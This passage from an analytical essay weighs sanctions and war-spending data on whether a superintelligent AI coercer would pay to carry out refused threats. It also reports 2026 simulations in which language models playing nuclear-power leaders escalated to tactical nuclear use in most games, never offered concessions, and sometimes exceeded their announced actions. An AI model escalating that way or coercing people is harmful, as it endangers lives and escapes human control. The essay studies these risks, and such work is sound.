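| Arab League against the Netherlands, 1973 | 4% | 0.9 times | Net gain |

Iraq is the extreme case. The embargo cost the country about half of its output each year, but if the senders had lost as many dollars as Iraq did, the loss would have been only about 0.3 percent of their combined income. This fits premise 3 of the skeptics' argument, that the coercer will spend only a small share of its resources, but it also shows that a small share doesn't mean the harm to the target is small.

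The net gains don't fit well with premise 1, which treats carrying out a threat as a waste. In the Malawi case, the senders restricted aid or other finance but not trade. Senders that withhold aid save the money they would have given, and in more than a quarter of the cases with modest goals, the sender made a small net gain. These coercers withdraw a benefit, whereas a coercer that had to create minds in order to harm them would use resources it could otherwise keep.

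Carrying out a threat can also fail to hurt the target. According to Econlib, Australia stopped shipping uranium to France in 1983 over its nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The price of uranium then fell by nearly half, and France bought replacements for less than it had agreed to pay Australia. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that Yugoslavia gained 2.5 percent of its GNP per year after the Soviet bloc cut it off in 1948, because Western countries sent so much aid. A coercer may therefore need a larger threat if rich outsiders would offset the target's losses.

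### How often senders follow through

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a dataset that covers threats more thoroughly. Nearly half of its 1,412 cases are purely trade disputes. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases, or 60 percent, and only threatened them in the other 567. The dataset grades most costs as minor, major or severe, so it doesn't give them as shares of income either.

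The 60 percent differs from the rate at which senders carried out refused threats, because some senders imposed sanctions without warning and some targets gave in before the sender had to act. Morgan and colleagues count 262 successes at the threat stage, including negotiated settlements. Subtracting these from the 567 threats that ended without sanctions leaves 305 that ended with neither a recorded success nor sanctions. If all 845 impositions had followed a threat, senders would have carried out about 73 percent of refused threats. If half of them came without warning, the rate would be about 58 percent. Both figures are rough, since the outcomes of many cases are unknown, but they suggest that states often carry out refused threats and also often back down.

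These numbers come from a selected group of conflicts. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so imposed sanctions tend to involve the more stubborn targets. In Hufbauer and colleagues' collection, nine of the 11 threat-only cases succeeded, compared with about a third of all observations. They describe the threat-only successes as easy victories over targets that were probably already inclined to change course. Their collection may also miss threats that governments made in private and never carried out.

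Selection also affects the spending figures, because governments choose which disputes to pursue and which measures to use, and may avoid threats that would be expensive to carry out. Hufbauer and colleagues add that senders often choose limited sanctions because their goals are limited or they care more about satisfying voters than about whether the sanctions work. Low average spending therefore shows what senders were willing to spend, which may be much less than a reliable threat would have required. With Iraq excluded, successful sanctions cost targets about twice as large a share of GNP as failed ones did, as one would expect if the harm has to match the demand.

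### Spending in wars for survival

States spend far more when they are fighting for survival. By the usual estimates, the United States devoted around 40 percent of its output to the military at the height of the Second World War, and Britain about half. Even a threat of war can be expensive. Yugoslavia spent 22 percent of its national income on its military in the early 1950s, when its conflict with the Soviet bloc was at its worst.

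Most war spending is meant to improve a side's chance of winning, so it differs from spending to carry out a threat after the target has refused. It therefore doesn't show that a coercer would spend a few hundredths of a percent of its resources when little is at stake and half of them when its survival is. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains the difference with a standard model in which two sides fight over a pot of resources. If each has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20 percent of the pot, each can expect to end up with 40 percent of the original amount. A side that would otherwise have received only 30 percent gains by fighting, whereas Alice can't win anything by pressing her button after Bob has refused.

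Much of the spending is also defensive. Britain had to pay for fighter planes whether or not it wanted to punish Germany, and Yugoslavia was the target of the Soviet campaign. A limited war is a closer parallel to carrying out a threat. Goldstein notes that a side may fight one to improve its position in a later settlement, much as a coercer might carry out part of its threat in the hope that the target will give in.

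Sanctions provide a slightly cleaner test of whether coercers spend more when the stakes are higher. In Hufbauer and colleagues' tables, those imposing sanctions suffered a major loss in only six episodes. Two were the embargoes of the world wars, and a third was the effort to get Iraq out of Kuwait before the 1991 war. The others were the Arab League's boycott of Israel, the Soviet break with China in 1960 and Indonesia's confrontation with Malaysia. All six were serious conflicts, which supports the idea that states accept larger losses when more is at stake.

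The Arab oil embargo of 1973 is a counterexample, because the states that imposed it made a net gain even though they sought a major change in policy. How much a coercer spends depends on the means it has as well as on what it wants. The formula for the smallest threat that works accounts for those means through the threat ratio.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested whether language models' actions match their stated intentions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's current choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

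The models did what they had announced about 70 percent of the time. Claude matched its announcements in 84 percent of its mildest actions, but 60 percent of its most severe actions went further than it had announced, and none fell short. Grouping the actions by their own severity probably exaggerates this pattern, since an action near the top of the scale can rarely be milder than the one announced. Still, the pattern suggests that bluffing was not the main problem in these games.

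| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row covers only three games. Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation made its already severe choices worse. Threats and attacks rarely got the other side to back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats, for which he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time, and only 18 percent of the time once a model had used tactical weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which varied in size.

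GPT-5.2 seemed more willing to use nuclear weapons when more was at stake. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time. It used them in every game with a deadline, after which a losing position would become final. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

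None of this measures an execution share. The scale records an action's severity, not how much of a state's resources it uses. A nuclear strike in the game could win territory as well as punish a refusal, and the announcements were statements of intent and need not have been conditional on the other side refusing a demand. The results are therefore closer to evidence about war than about Alice's button.

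A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), measured threats and attacks separately. It gave eight models 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in under 2 percent. Each scenario ended with a single recommendation, so no target ever refused and no model had to decide whether to carry out its threat.

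Jensen and colleagues also added two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and one suggesting a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the combined rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the other five. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increase may have come from the suggestion rather than the higher stakes.

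Both studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. Some of the difference arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers, and a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. But even with a 2 percent chance on each turn, a given side would use one in only about 28 percent of games of average length, well below GPT-5.2's 64 percent. The scenarios also differed, but a conflict in which each side keeps responding to the other probably brings out behavior that single questions don't.

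Models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A target that judged such a model's threats by running one copy of it could easily be misled.

Other experiments test how the target responds to a threat. In the 101 scenarios that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote, a model could only give in to a threat or refuse, and nobody then carried the threat out. None of these three studies directly tests the skeptics' argument. A direct test would give a model a budget that it had reason to keep, let a target refuse the model's demand, and record how much the model spent on punishment when punishment could no longer change anything.

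### Applying the evidence to superintelligent systems

The best reason to take evidence from human conflicts seriously is that the incentives don't depend on who faces them. Goldstein argues that his analysis depends more on the structure of the game than on whether a party is a single AI system, a group of copies or a government. A superintelligent coercer would still have to decide what its demand was worth and give up resources to carry out many kinds of threat.

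However, he limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. If one side is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, and bargaining models are no longer much use, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. The imbalance in the sanctions data is milder, but most senders still had far larger economies than their targets. The data may therefore be a reasonable guide to a superintelligent system that threatens someone much weaker, but a poor one to two systems of equal strength. The world wars may be more informative about equals, but they mixed punishment with conquest and defense.

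Human wars also have limits that AI systems might not share. Schelling observed that enemies can often settle on a conspicuous boundary, such as a shoreline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, without discussing it. Goldstein illustrates why they need one with a game in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If either side expects the other to fight without limits, it does best to do the same. He worries that AI systems and humans would lack shared boundaries, because an AI system might have no cities or civilians of its own. This concern may not apply between two AI systems, which might have more in common with each other and could perhaps write verifiable limits into their code.

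Rapid growth in capabilities could also make AI conflicts more intense than human ones. A side that expects its rival to overtake it may prefer to fight now, because the rival could later reopen any bargain. Goldstein expects shifts in power to be especially large and sudden with AI. A coercer that expects to be overtaken might spend a share of its resources that few governments would consider outside a major war.

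Sanctions also differ in purpose from the threats in the skeptics' argument. Governments often impose sanctions to impress allies or voters, and would count them as partly successful even if the target never changed its policy. Firms that lose business also push back, as American farmers and exporters did over the 1980 grain embargo against the Soviet Union. Congress later limited how long a president could block farm exports without its approval. A superintelligent coercer might have no voters to impress, which would give it less reason to spend, and no exporters to restrain it, which would let it spend more.

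The experiments with language models are useful because they test actual AI systems, whose successors may behave in some of the same ways. But these models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about the Cold War, and Payne asked them to play national leaders, one of whom was described as unpredictable. The models' refusal to make concessions might reflect a settled preference or their idea of how such a leader behaves. They also had nothing of their own to lose, whereas premise 1 concerns an agent that would rather keep its resources for its own goals.
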